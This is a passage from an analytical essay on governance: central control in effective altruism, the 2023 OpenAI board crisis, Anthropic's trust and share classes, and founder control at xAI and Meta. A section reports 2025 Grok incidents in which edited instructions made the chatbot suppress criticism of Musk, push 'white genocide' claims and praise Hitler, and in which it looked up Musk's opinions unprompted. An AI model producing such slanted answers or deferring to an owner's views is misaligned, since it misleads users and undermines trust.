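MacAskill argues for more central control mainly because some problems affect the whole movement, such as members who behave badly or a controversial donor. Charities also lack prices that show which services people most need, so they cannot use Hayek's answer to the coordination problem. Without coordination, the most optimistic person decides whether a project goes ahead. If ten people independently consider a harmful project and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of them launches it is about 65%. MacAskill adds that a centralised movement can decentralise more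 easily than a decentralised one can centralise.

In favour of decentralisation, he thought that people in each country and field know best what will work there, and that competition improves services. He also worried that a central body would entrench the founders' mistaken beliefs. His most important objection was that such a body could not force anyone to obey it. He leaned towards decentralisation, though without much confidence, and hoped effective altruism would become more like an academic field, where people offer journals, conferences and job boards that others are free to ignore.

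Critics replied that the movement was highly centralised by his own figures, because whoever controls most of the money can decide which projects exist, regardless of the formal structure. A standard measure of concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the squared funding shares. With one funder at 70%, the result is between 1.7 and 2.04 however the others divide the remaining 30%, so funding was about as concentrated as it would be with two equal funders.

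Defenders answered that Open Philanthropy did not use its influence to control organisations, which made their own plans. When two people thought that the Centre for Effective Altruism was serving some student groups badly, they set up a rival project and Open Philanthropy funded it. This is good evidence that people could correct the central organisations' errors, but they still needed the main funder's approval, so the arrangement works less well when the funder itself is wrong.

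MacAskill distinguishes between acting on orders, deferring to someone's judgement and being persuaded by their reasons. He thinks orders are rare in effective altruism but deference is fairly common. A dominant funder can therefore have great influence without giving instructions, because applicants will guess what it wants.

Elections do not necessarily solve this. The paying members of Norway's national group elect its board at an annual assembly, so formal authority is widely dispersed. But for some years membership fees covered little more than the cost of the assembly, and most of the group's money came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which relied heavily on Open Philanthropy.

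The collapse of FTX can be used to argue for or against centralised leadership. A central body could have investigated Bankman-Fried on everyone's behalf, but if it had approved him, it would have committed the whole movement to the same mistake. The independent organisations survived his fall, as one would expect in a decentralised movement. However, losing his funding made the movement more dependent on its other large funder.

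### Informal leaders in AI safety

By 2026 some people were applying Freeman's argument to AI safety, a field that tries to prevent AI from causing catastrophes and shares many people and donors with effective altruism. They say neither community has a recognised leader any more, and many people now call themselves only "adjacent" to effective altruism. MacAskill had wanted to stop being the face of the movement, but having fewer famous leaders did not mean that influence was evenly spread.

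On this account, much of the influence now lies with three groups that never asked to lead. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving, supplies more than half of the funding. This figure and MacAskill's 70% cover different spending, so they do not show that the foundation's share has fallen. Anthropic, an AI company, makes research topics popular by working on them. Constellation is a research centre that began as a group of friends sharing an office. People from several influential organisations meet there over lunch, and newcomers can learn things that outsiders don't hear.

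This closely resembles Freeman's friendship network, though the evidence is mostly impressions from people in the field. The influential people may also deserve their influence, since some of them have done excellent research. The complaint is that the wider community can't withdraw that influence if those people start to make mistakes.

The proposed remedy is formal leadership, perhaps an elected body with a clear mandate and short terms. But some people in AI safety want to halt the development of advanced AI while others work at the companies building it, so they are unlikely to accept the same leader. Before electing anyone, they would have to agree on who could vote. An elected body would also have little power over a funder or company that did not need its approval. Freeman's own remedy seems easier to achieve: the group delegates specific tasks to people who must answer to it, for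 example by choosing a spokesperson for a single issue.

Having more donors could spread power more than holding an election would. People in the field have been expecting a lot of new money if Anthropic goes public. But donors who made their fortunes at the same company may share its views about which research matters, in which case a hundred of them could be little better than one at noticing what the company has got wrong.

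## Boards and trusts that can remove the leader: OpenAI and Anthropic

The most influential people in effective altruism had not been appointed, so nobody could remove them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried to avoid that problem. Each gave power over who leads the company to a small group that ordinary investors do not choose. At OpenAI this group is the board of a non-profit organisation, and at Anthropic it is a trust. Each group's job is to protect humanity's interests when these conflict with profit. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

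### The power to dismiss Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory funded by donations. By 2019 its directors had realised that donations would not pay for their plans, so they moved the business into a new company that could take investors' money. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and later committed up to $13 billion, for 49% of the company.

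Microsoft invested in the new company, but the non-profit's directors controlled it, and only they could elect or remove each other. OpenAI warned all investors that its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Altman had helped design this structure.

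By late 2023 OpenAI's board had six members, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive. Most boards can dismiss a chief executive, but shareholders who dislike the decision can usually vote the directors out, whereas nobody could vote out OpenAI's directors.

### Five days in November

On 17 November 2023 the board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. It gave no examples. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal along with three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, lost his board seat and resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

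Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. A few hours later Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company.

On Monday most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Fried and Reiter report that 700 of the 770 employees eventually made the threat. Sutskever signed and said publicly he regretted his part in the dismissal.

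The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

### Why a lawful dismissal failed

OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to choose its leader, but they could not make 700 people work for the one they chose. So Altman's supporters never had to show that his dismissal was illegal.

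An employee who threatens to resign alone has little influence, because the company can replace her and she would lose her salary and shares. A threat by nearly everyone has more influence, but it is hard to organise because each person wants to know that the others will go through with it. The letter solved this problem by showing employees how many colleagues had signed. Microsoft's offer then removed most of the remaining risk, because people who left could expect to do the same work with the same colleagues. If everyone who signed had left, the directors would have controlled a company of about 70 people.

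This threat worked even though the directors had no duty to protect investors and had already accepted a serious risk of ruining them, because a mass departure would not have stopped the work. The same researchers would have carried on building similar systems at Microsoft, an ordinary company whose shareholders elect its board, and the non-profit would have lost its influence over them. So even directors who cared only about the mission could not have served it by holding out.

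The directors seem to have thought hard about Altman's conduct and much less about the damage that removing him could do. Employees, investors and Microsoft increased that damage after the board had acted, over three days in which the board offered them hardly any explanation.

Many of the United Farm Workers' lawyers left after Cesar Chavez won the vote on their pay, but their departure strengthened his control. They left because they had lost, whereas OpenAI's staff threatened to leave while the board could still change its mind, and the staff could all go to the same place.

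The letter is poor evidence of whether Altman deserved his job. As Time points out, the employees held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion, and the dismissal seemed likely to destroy much of that value. Others may have signed out of loyalty or because the board would not explain its decision. Even employees who privately agreed with the directors had good reason to sign once most of their colleagues had.

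Employees could in principle use the same power against a chief executive, but they would need to be almost unanimous and have another employer willing to hire them all. Their threat would also be weaker if AI systems did most of the research, because the company would lose less when people walked out.

### Safety or trust?

People still disagree about why the board acted. OpenAI's new directors commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the decision, not concerns about AI safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, accepts this finding but calls the precise dynamics contested. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed OpenAI's safety mission required it.

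Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not on friendly terms with Altman.

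This testimony supports the review's emphasis on trust, but it doesn't rule out safety as a motive. A board that must judge whether a company's AI is safe relies on what the chief executive tells it. If the directors thought they could not believe Altman about ordinary matters, they also had reason to doubt what he told them about safety.

Sutskever sat on the board and so had direct access to it, but he still held back his complaint for a year, until he expected a majority to listen. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates withhold information from a leader who can overrule them, whereas Sutskever withheld it from other directors because he thought they were too close to the leader.

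The dismissal probably left OpenAI's more cautious researchers with less influence. Sutskever and Murati left in 2024 and started rival companies. Jan Leike, who led some of the safety work, resigned in May of that year and moved to Anthropic. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Some of these people might have left anyway, since disagreements about safety at OpenAI went back years. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI before starting their company in 2021.

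### OpenAI's safety committee and its chief executive

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares, but it can appoint and remove every director of the business whatever the size of its stake. It can also veto major transactions.

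Fried and Reiter say that the directors of the business must ignore investors' interests on questions of safety and security. They doubt that the new structure has made a repeat of 2023 much less likely, because investors still can't dismiss the people who control the company.

Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business; when Fried and Reiter wrote, all but one did. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did, but worries that directors with both roles may be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are now partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the business's board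 without a vote.

The overlap also has an advantage, because directors on both boards see the company's plans early, whereas a completely separate board would depend on what the company chose to report. Kolter and Christiano are more independent, but they will have little basis for objecting if their colleagues on the other board don't keep them informed.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted this in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, which gives the committee's power some backing outside the company.

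The committee's power to halt a release may prove more useful than the power to dismiss Altman. A board that can only dismiss its chief executive has to tolerate any error less damaging than losing him, and after 2023 its members know how damaging that can be. Halting one release does much less harm. A month's delay might annoy employees, but few would move to another company over it, so the committee can act sooner and on smaller worries.

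Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule him, but it has to know when to do so, and he and his staff see the evidence first and make the routine decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Altman keeps real authority over every release that the committee does not understand well enough to question.

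Outsiders may find it hard to tell how often that happens because, as Aprill notes, companies don't have to publish much about their governance. OpenAI's structure could also change again. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

### Who votes on what at Anthropic

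Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares.

| Who holds the shares | What they can vote on |
|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | The election and removal of a majority of the directors, currently four of seven |
| Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders (Class F) | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other three directors |
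| Public investors, founders and other shareholders (Class A) | The same general matters, with the remaining 49.9% |
| Employees other than the co-founders (Class E) | A few limited matters |
| Mainly business partners (Class N) | Generally nothing |

The trust has room for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, and its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trustees do not run Anthropic or set its strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot themselves dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. If the directors refused to dismiss him, the trustees would first have to replace enough of them.

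The seven founders in Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that Mann has no vote there, although Anthropic still considers him a co-founder. Each of the seven has one vote, and a majority normally decides how to cast the 50.1%, so four founders can outvote all the other shareholders. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven owns about 3.2% of the Class A shares, so four of them together own only about 13%.

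Dario Amodei can therefore lose a vote among the founders. If no majority emerges, the special share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, in the same proportions, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. A deadlock would give ordinary investors the deciding say, so the founders have a strong reason to settle their differences in private.

The founders have also planned for their control to end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the special share after a further 450 days, without paying for it. Until then, control may become more concentrated as founders leave. If only three are left and each still has one vote, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

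Once the special share is gone, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that companies once used staggered terms of this kind to discourage hostile takeovers. The trust would keep its own rights if its share still existed. These provisions determine who will hold the votes after the founders have left, but they do not prepare anyone to do Dario Amodei's job.

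Because the trust controls a majority of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats the company as a "controlled company" and does not require an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The founders also helped to select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

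### How shareholders could override the trust

Before the listing, critics mostly worried that the trust was too weak. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fried and Reiter describe the same provision as a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. When they wrote in May 2026, Anthropic had not made the full details public.

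Libnanews reports that the conditions for amending the trust's share are separate from the rules that end the founders' control. Stokel-Walker writes that changing Anthropic's structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. How well such conditions protect the trust depends on the majority they require and, even more, on who can vote.

Suppose that abolishing the trust took two-thirds of the votes, a threshold invented here to show why the founders' special share matters. If that share counted, the founders would have about 61% of the votes, with 50.1% through Founder LLC and 11% through their own shares. They would need only a few more percentage points to abolish the trust, and nobody could abolish it without them. If only Class A shares counted, the founders would have about 22%, and the other investors could abolish the trust over the founders' objection if about 86% of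 their shares backed the change.

Under the first rule, the trustees would depend on the founders whose company they oversee. Under the second, they would depend on investors, who have more reason to object when the trust delays a profitable product. Neither group would have to use its power often, because trustees who expect to lose their posts may avoid a confrontation.

The prospectus also does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

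### Do seven founders make seven opinions?

Anthropic argues that its founders should control the company because markets would push it towards short-term profit and the founders are the best people to resist that pressure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the company describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic also claims to have a "low-ego, truth-seeking" culture, and it warns investors that it may make decisions that lower the value of their shares. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

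They have also stayed together longer than most founding teams, and some have known each other for more than a decade. That makes it easier to act on one plan and probably makes a founder more willing to raise an awkward point with the others. But they also left the same company over similar concerns and built another around a shared theory of AI, so after working together for that long they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

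Suppose each of the seven founders gets one important question in five wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 3% of the time. If they always think alike, a majority will be wrong 20% of the time, just like a single founder. If they think alike on half the questions and judge the rest independently, a majority will be wrong about 12% of the time. The correlation between their errors is then 0.5, and by the variance formula for correlated errors the seven founders are equivalent to 1.75 independent judges.

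Nobody has measured the real correlation, and it must differ between subjects. Seven people who do different jobs, from buying computing power to studying how models work, may well correct each other on technical questions. They are less likely to correct each other on the beliefs that brought them together, such as how dangerous AI will be and whether a careful company should help to build it.

A column published by NDTV makes the more hostile version of this argument. It predicts that the founders will stay in "ideological lockstep" with Dario Amodei, and reports that former employees found the company's view of existential risk hard to contradict. The column doesn't give the number of former employees or an example of a decision that went wrong as a result, so it is better evidence that groupthink is a risk than that it has occurred.

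The column also puts each founder's fortune at about $20 billion. Even after giving away 80%, each would have $4 billion that depended on Anthropic's success. That stake biases them all in the same direction, so asking more founders would not reduce the bias. The trustees should be more useful here because they have no such stake. For the same reason, a future trustee whom the founders had no part in choosing would probably add more to the company's judgement than an eighth founder.

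### Guardians who do too much

The complaint that Anthropic's trust is weak is an example of a common criticism of all such arrangements, that the guardians will do too little. Guardians have no financial incentive to pursue the mission, while investors, founders and employees with shares all press them to let the company make money. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much, hurting both investors and the mission.

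Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies created a board with a majority of independent directors, who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. The board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years.

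In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold the ice cream in Israel, because they considered sales there inconsistent with their social mission. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response, and years of lawsuits followed. Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls for as long as he wished. He had previously needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his licence, so the directors' decision ended up strengthening his position.

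Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble", because the guardians harmed the investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter put OpenAI in the same category. Its board nearly wiped out the investors, then lost most of its own members and several of the researchers most concerned about safety. They call the chance of another such failure "Ben & Jerry's risk". Anthropic's kill switch reduces this risk, since trustees who know that investors can remove them should be more careful, but it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

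The argument rests on very few cases. Fried and Reiter found only three companies where people not chosen by investors could override the investors for a mission that clearly conflicted with profit. They exclude Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk and Hershey, whose controlling foundations mostly want what investors want. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

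Both failures can also be explained in other ways. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute and the company's market value fell by billions, but it had other troubles in those years, including a failed bid for a large consumer health business. If the outside review of OpenAI is right that safety did not prompt Altman's dismissal, then the board mishandled a chief executive it distrusted, which could happen at a company with no guardians.

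Both cases also count against the kill switch, because the guardians could forbid something but did not control what they needed to enforce the ban. Unilever still ran the ice cream business, and OpenAI's employees could take their skills elsewhere. Weaker guardians would have avoided these defeats because they would not have tried to impose a ban. Guardians with better information and smaller powers that they could use early, such as the right to delay a release, might also have avoided them.

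Defenders of Anthropic's trust argue that it addresses a gap in the law. Directors of a public benefit corporation may put the public ahead of profit, but, as Anthropic explains, they are not answerable to the public if they fail to. The trust gives trustees with no financial interest in the company the power to replace directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe it as an attempt to fine-tune corporate governance, with the trustees gaining power over the board gradually. The three worked on the trust as Anthropic's lawyers, so they know it well but are not neutral.

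In November 2023, investors asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he said no. He was right that the trust would have to act through directors and that shareholders had a way to override it, but neither provision would stop employees from leaving together if new directors dismissed Dario Amodei. The founders would be at least as hard to replace as Altman was, and they would still hold 50.1% of the general votes.

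Fried and Reiter doubt whether such guardians at one or two companies can help much when rivals without them will take up any profitable work the guardians turn down. They recognise that AI could threaten humanity and that governments have limited ability to regulate it, and they do not claim to know whether society would be better off without the guardians.

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, goes further and argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all resolve such conflicts in favour of financial interests, despite their different legal structures. If OpenAI and Anthropic behave much like Google, an ordinary for-profit company, their guardians have not yet made much visible difference. That could be because the guardians are weak, or because all three companies need enormous sums for computing and compete for the same customers. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus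 that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The trust's influence will be easier to judge once the company has faced a large, profitable opportunity that the trustees wanted it to refuse.

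## Laboratories their founder controls: xAI and Meta

xAI and Meta have no equivalent of OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust, which can at least replace the directors who choose the chief executive. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook, now called Meta, which makes the Llama and Muse models. Each founder holds most of the votes in his company, so the other shareholders could not remove him even if they all agreed.

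### How a minority owner outvotes everyone else

Both companies have ordinary Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and super-voting Class B shares, which carry ten. Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of the company, all in Class B shares, and everyone else owns Class A shares. He has 10f votes for every 1 − f votes the others have, so he outvotes them whenever f is more than 1/11, or about 9%.

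| | Musk at SpaceX | Zuckerberg at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the votes | 82.3% | 60.8% |
| Share of the company | just under half | 13.5% |
| Smallest stake that would still control the board | about 4% | about 9% |

The first row comes from the companies' filings. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes after its stock market listing at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale bought all the extra shares on offer. The banks did buy them all, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Zuckerberg's figure is from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). The other rows are rough calculations from the share counts and prices in the same filings.

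Musk owns so much of SpaceX that he would be hard to outvote even if every share had one vote. Zuckerberg owns less than a seventh of Meta, so his control depends entirely on his shares carrying extra votes.

SpaceX also gives Musk protection beyond super-voting shares. Class B shareholders vote as a separate group to elect 51% of the directors, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chair. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter from fund overseers pointing out that, "as a mathematical matter", he can lose his job only by voting against himself. Wang and Binnie report for Reuters that boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, even at companies with super-voting shares. Directors at those companies can therefore dismiss a founder before he uses his votes to replace them.

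Musk could keep control with such a small stake because of the separate vote. Class B shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them, so each sale reduces the number of votes he needs to keep control. Other people hold only about 570 million Class B shares, and he needs slightly more than that to outvote them. He could therefore sell about nine-tenths of his shares and still choose most of the directors. CII (2026), an association of large investors, objected that these rights last as long as a single Class B share exists.

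Like Anthropic, SpaceX is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and nominations. It intends to use some of these exemptions. Musk's votes already keep him in his job, but the exemptions may leave him with fewer directors willing to tell him he is wrong.

All of Meta's directors except Zuckerberg count as independent, meaning they have no significant ties to the company, but they owe their seats to his votes. One of them, Dina Powell McCormick, left the board in December 2025 and now works for him.

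Meta's shareholders have ways to object that SpaceX's mostly lack. Some sued Meta's directors over privacy failures and settled for $190 million in 2025. SpaceX's shareholders need a 3% stake, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, to bring that kind of lawsuit on the company's behalf or to put most proposals to a vote.

At Meta, a pension fund proposed in 2026 that every share should have one vote. The fund said 88% of outside shareholders had backed the idea the year before. If the same proportion did so again and every share voted, the proposal would still lose, with 34.5% of the votes. Barchart (2026) reports that the outside investors' proposals failed at the meeting in May.

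### A data centre in 122 days

Musk and eleven others launched xAI in 2023, long after OpenAI and Google had started. Its clearest success was in building data centres quickly. SpaceX says that xAI had the first 100,000 processors of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, running in 122 days. At a second site, Colossus II, xAI brought 110,000 newer processors into service in 91 days and as many again in another 64 days. SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre.

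The benchmark makes Colossus look better than a fair comparison would, because it is for data centres built on empty land and xAI moved into an existing factory. Opponents have also sued or threatened to sue over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, which they say the company ran without the required permits. SpaceX says it has obtained the permits but that the outcome of the legal action is uncertain.

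Still, 122 days is very fast for a project of this size, and having a single decision-maker probably helped. Musk could commit billions of dollars to a company with little revenue without first persuading a sceptical board.

xAI's models caught up quickly too. In February 2025, less than two years after Musk announced the company, Grok 3 reached the top of a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model produced them. Central control was not the only reason, since many of Musk's co-founders had already built models at companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

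Control of several companies also let Musk pay for xAI's losses by merging it with SpaceX, which had a profitable business. SpaceX's AI business, which includes the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. Its capital spending was $12.7 billion, compared with $8 billion for rockets and satellites together. The division that runs Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. An independent xAI would have had to keep persuading outsiders to cover its losses.

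### Rebuilding xAI

In February 2026, just after co-founders Jimmy Ba and Tony Wu left xAI, Musk told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" (Arroyo, 2026, *Elon Musk restructures xAI's teams following co-founders' departure*). He was dividing the company into four teams and put co-founders in charge of three: Manuel Kroiss on coding, Guodong Zhang on video, and Toby Pohlen on a project to run a software company with AI agents.

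The new arrangement lasted about a month. In March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. By then Zhang and Pohlen had also left. Only two of Musk's eleven co-founders, Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, remained, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. Musk had conceded that Grok was behind its rivals at coding, and he hired two senior people from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Both reported directly to him.

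In April SpaceX secured an option to buy Cursor, and in August it completed the purchase for $60 billion, equal to 70% of the $85.7 billion it had raised by listing its shares. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026), which is based on anonymous insiders, reports that Musk told his new employees at a staff meeting that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he needed them to catch up.

Some of the co-founders would probably have left any employer. Greg Yang stepped back because he had Lyme disease, and AI researchers change jobs often. But nine departures out of eleven within three years suggest a problem with the company. Yann LeCun, quoted in TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026), thinks Musk will find it very hard to hire top people because of how he treated the first team. LeCun is not a neutral source, since he runs a rival laboratory and has often quarrelled with Musk.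 Even so, the $60 billion price for a company suggests that its engineers would be hard to recruit individually.

The data centres have done better than the models. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI business's 2025 revenue. LeCun takes the rentals as a sign of failure, but renting out computing power you can't use profitably is also a sensible way to adapt, though it awkwardly makes Musk a supplier to a company he wants to overtake.

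Musk has also changed his mind about video. In February he predicted that most AI computing would go to real-time video and said xAI expected to lead in that area. In November 2026 SpaceX laid off about 60 people, most of the team behind its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

Grok remains a serious competitor but is not in the lead. SpaceX released Grok 4.6 in August 2026 and claimed that it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both rivals released stronger models within about three weeks, so even by SpaceX's account Grok matched them only briefly.

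### Who changed Grok's instructions?

Changing what a chatbot says can be much easier for a chief executive than changing what employees say, because employees have to be persuaded or ordered, and some will refuse. Grok receives standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation, and anyone who can edit them can alter its answers to everyone at once. In 2025 the public learned of four episodes in which Grok's instructions or design affected its answers on political subjects.

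| Month in 2025 | What users noticed | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February | Instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee made the change without asking, and Musk was not involved |
| May | Grok raised "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects | Somebody made an unauthorised change and got around the review process |
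| July | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | A faulty update, live for 16 hours, led Grok to echo extremist posts on X |
| July | Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions | The model was trying to match the views of the company or of Musk |

xAI admitted that the changes had happened and that its review process had failed. It apologised for the Hitler posts, and after the May episode it began publishing Grok's instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring. It has never said that Musk ordered any of the changes, and it did not name the person responsible in May.

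Critics suspect Musk because the answers often resembled his own opinions. He grew up in South Africa and had repeatedly made similar claims about violence against white farmers. In June 2025 he publicly called one of Grok's answers about political violence a "major fail" and said he was working on it. He also asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training. This is good evidence that he wanted to change Grok's politics and took part in doing so, but weak evidence that he wrote or approved any particular instruction. The Hitler posts embarrassed him as well as the company.

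For the organisation, it may not matter much whether Musk or an employee made the edits. Either nobody stopped Musk, or an employee could change what Grok told millions of people without a second person's approval. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, requiring a second approval is safer when a bad decision could do great harm. Users noticed the problems quickly because Grok posts in public, and xAI usually corrected them within hours or days. But even after the February episode showed that an employee could bypass review, somebody did so again in May.

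The last episode is different because, according to xAI, nobody had told Grok to consult Musk. Grok apparently did something similar to applicants in effective altruism, who guess what a dominant funder wants without being told. An edit to Grok's instructions was enough to discourage this.

### Meta's four changes of course

Zuckerberg has kept control of his company through several changes of strategy. In October 2021 he renamed Facebook "Meta" to show his commitment to the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. A year later Meta's share price had collapsed. Brad Gerstner, whose fund owned Meta shares, published a letter urging Zuckerberg to cut staff costs by at least 20% and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse.

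About two weeks later Zuckerberg announced 11,000 job cuts, which he may already have planned, and admitted that he had misjudged the company's growth. But he did not accept the limit on the metaverse. Reality Labs, Meta's metaverse division, lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $17.7 billion in 2024. In 2025 it accounted for 18% of Meta's costs, or about $21 billion, although part of that went on smart glasses.

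Meta became the best-known American supporter of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It released the first Llama model in February 2023, and in July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter arguing that open models were the way forward for AI. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. Within three months Zuckerberg had spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence group. The group recruited researchers from rivals with very large pay offers.

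Its first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, and outsiders could use it but not download it. In August Meta released a different model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights. Zuckerberg has therefore moved away from open models and then partly back in little more than a year.

Meta's statement of its values describes "moving fast in one direction together". The direction has changed often, but capital spending has risen from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025, and Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion in 2026. That maximum is 74% more than its operating profit in 2025.

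According to the pension fund that proposed equal votes for all shares, Meta lost $214 billion of its market value when investors became alarmed about AI spending in October 2025. A chief executive without voting control might have worried about his job, but Zuckerberg, who has that control, planned about twice as much spending for the following year.

Meta can change its AI plans without writing off most of its data centres, because they can train either open or closed models and can also improve the advertising that pays for them. Meta would have found it much harder to reuse a virtual world that proved unpopular.

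### Acting quickly and noticing late

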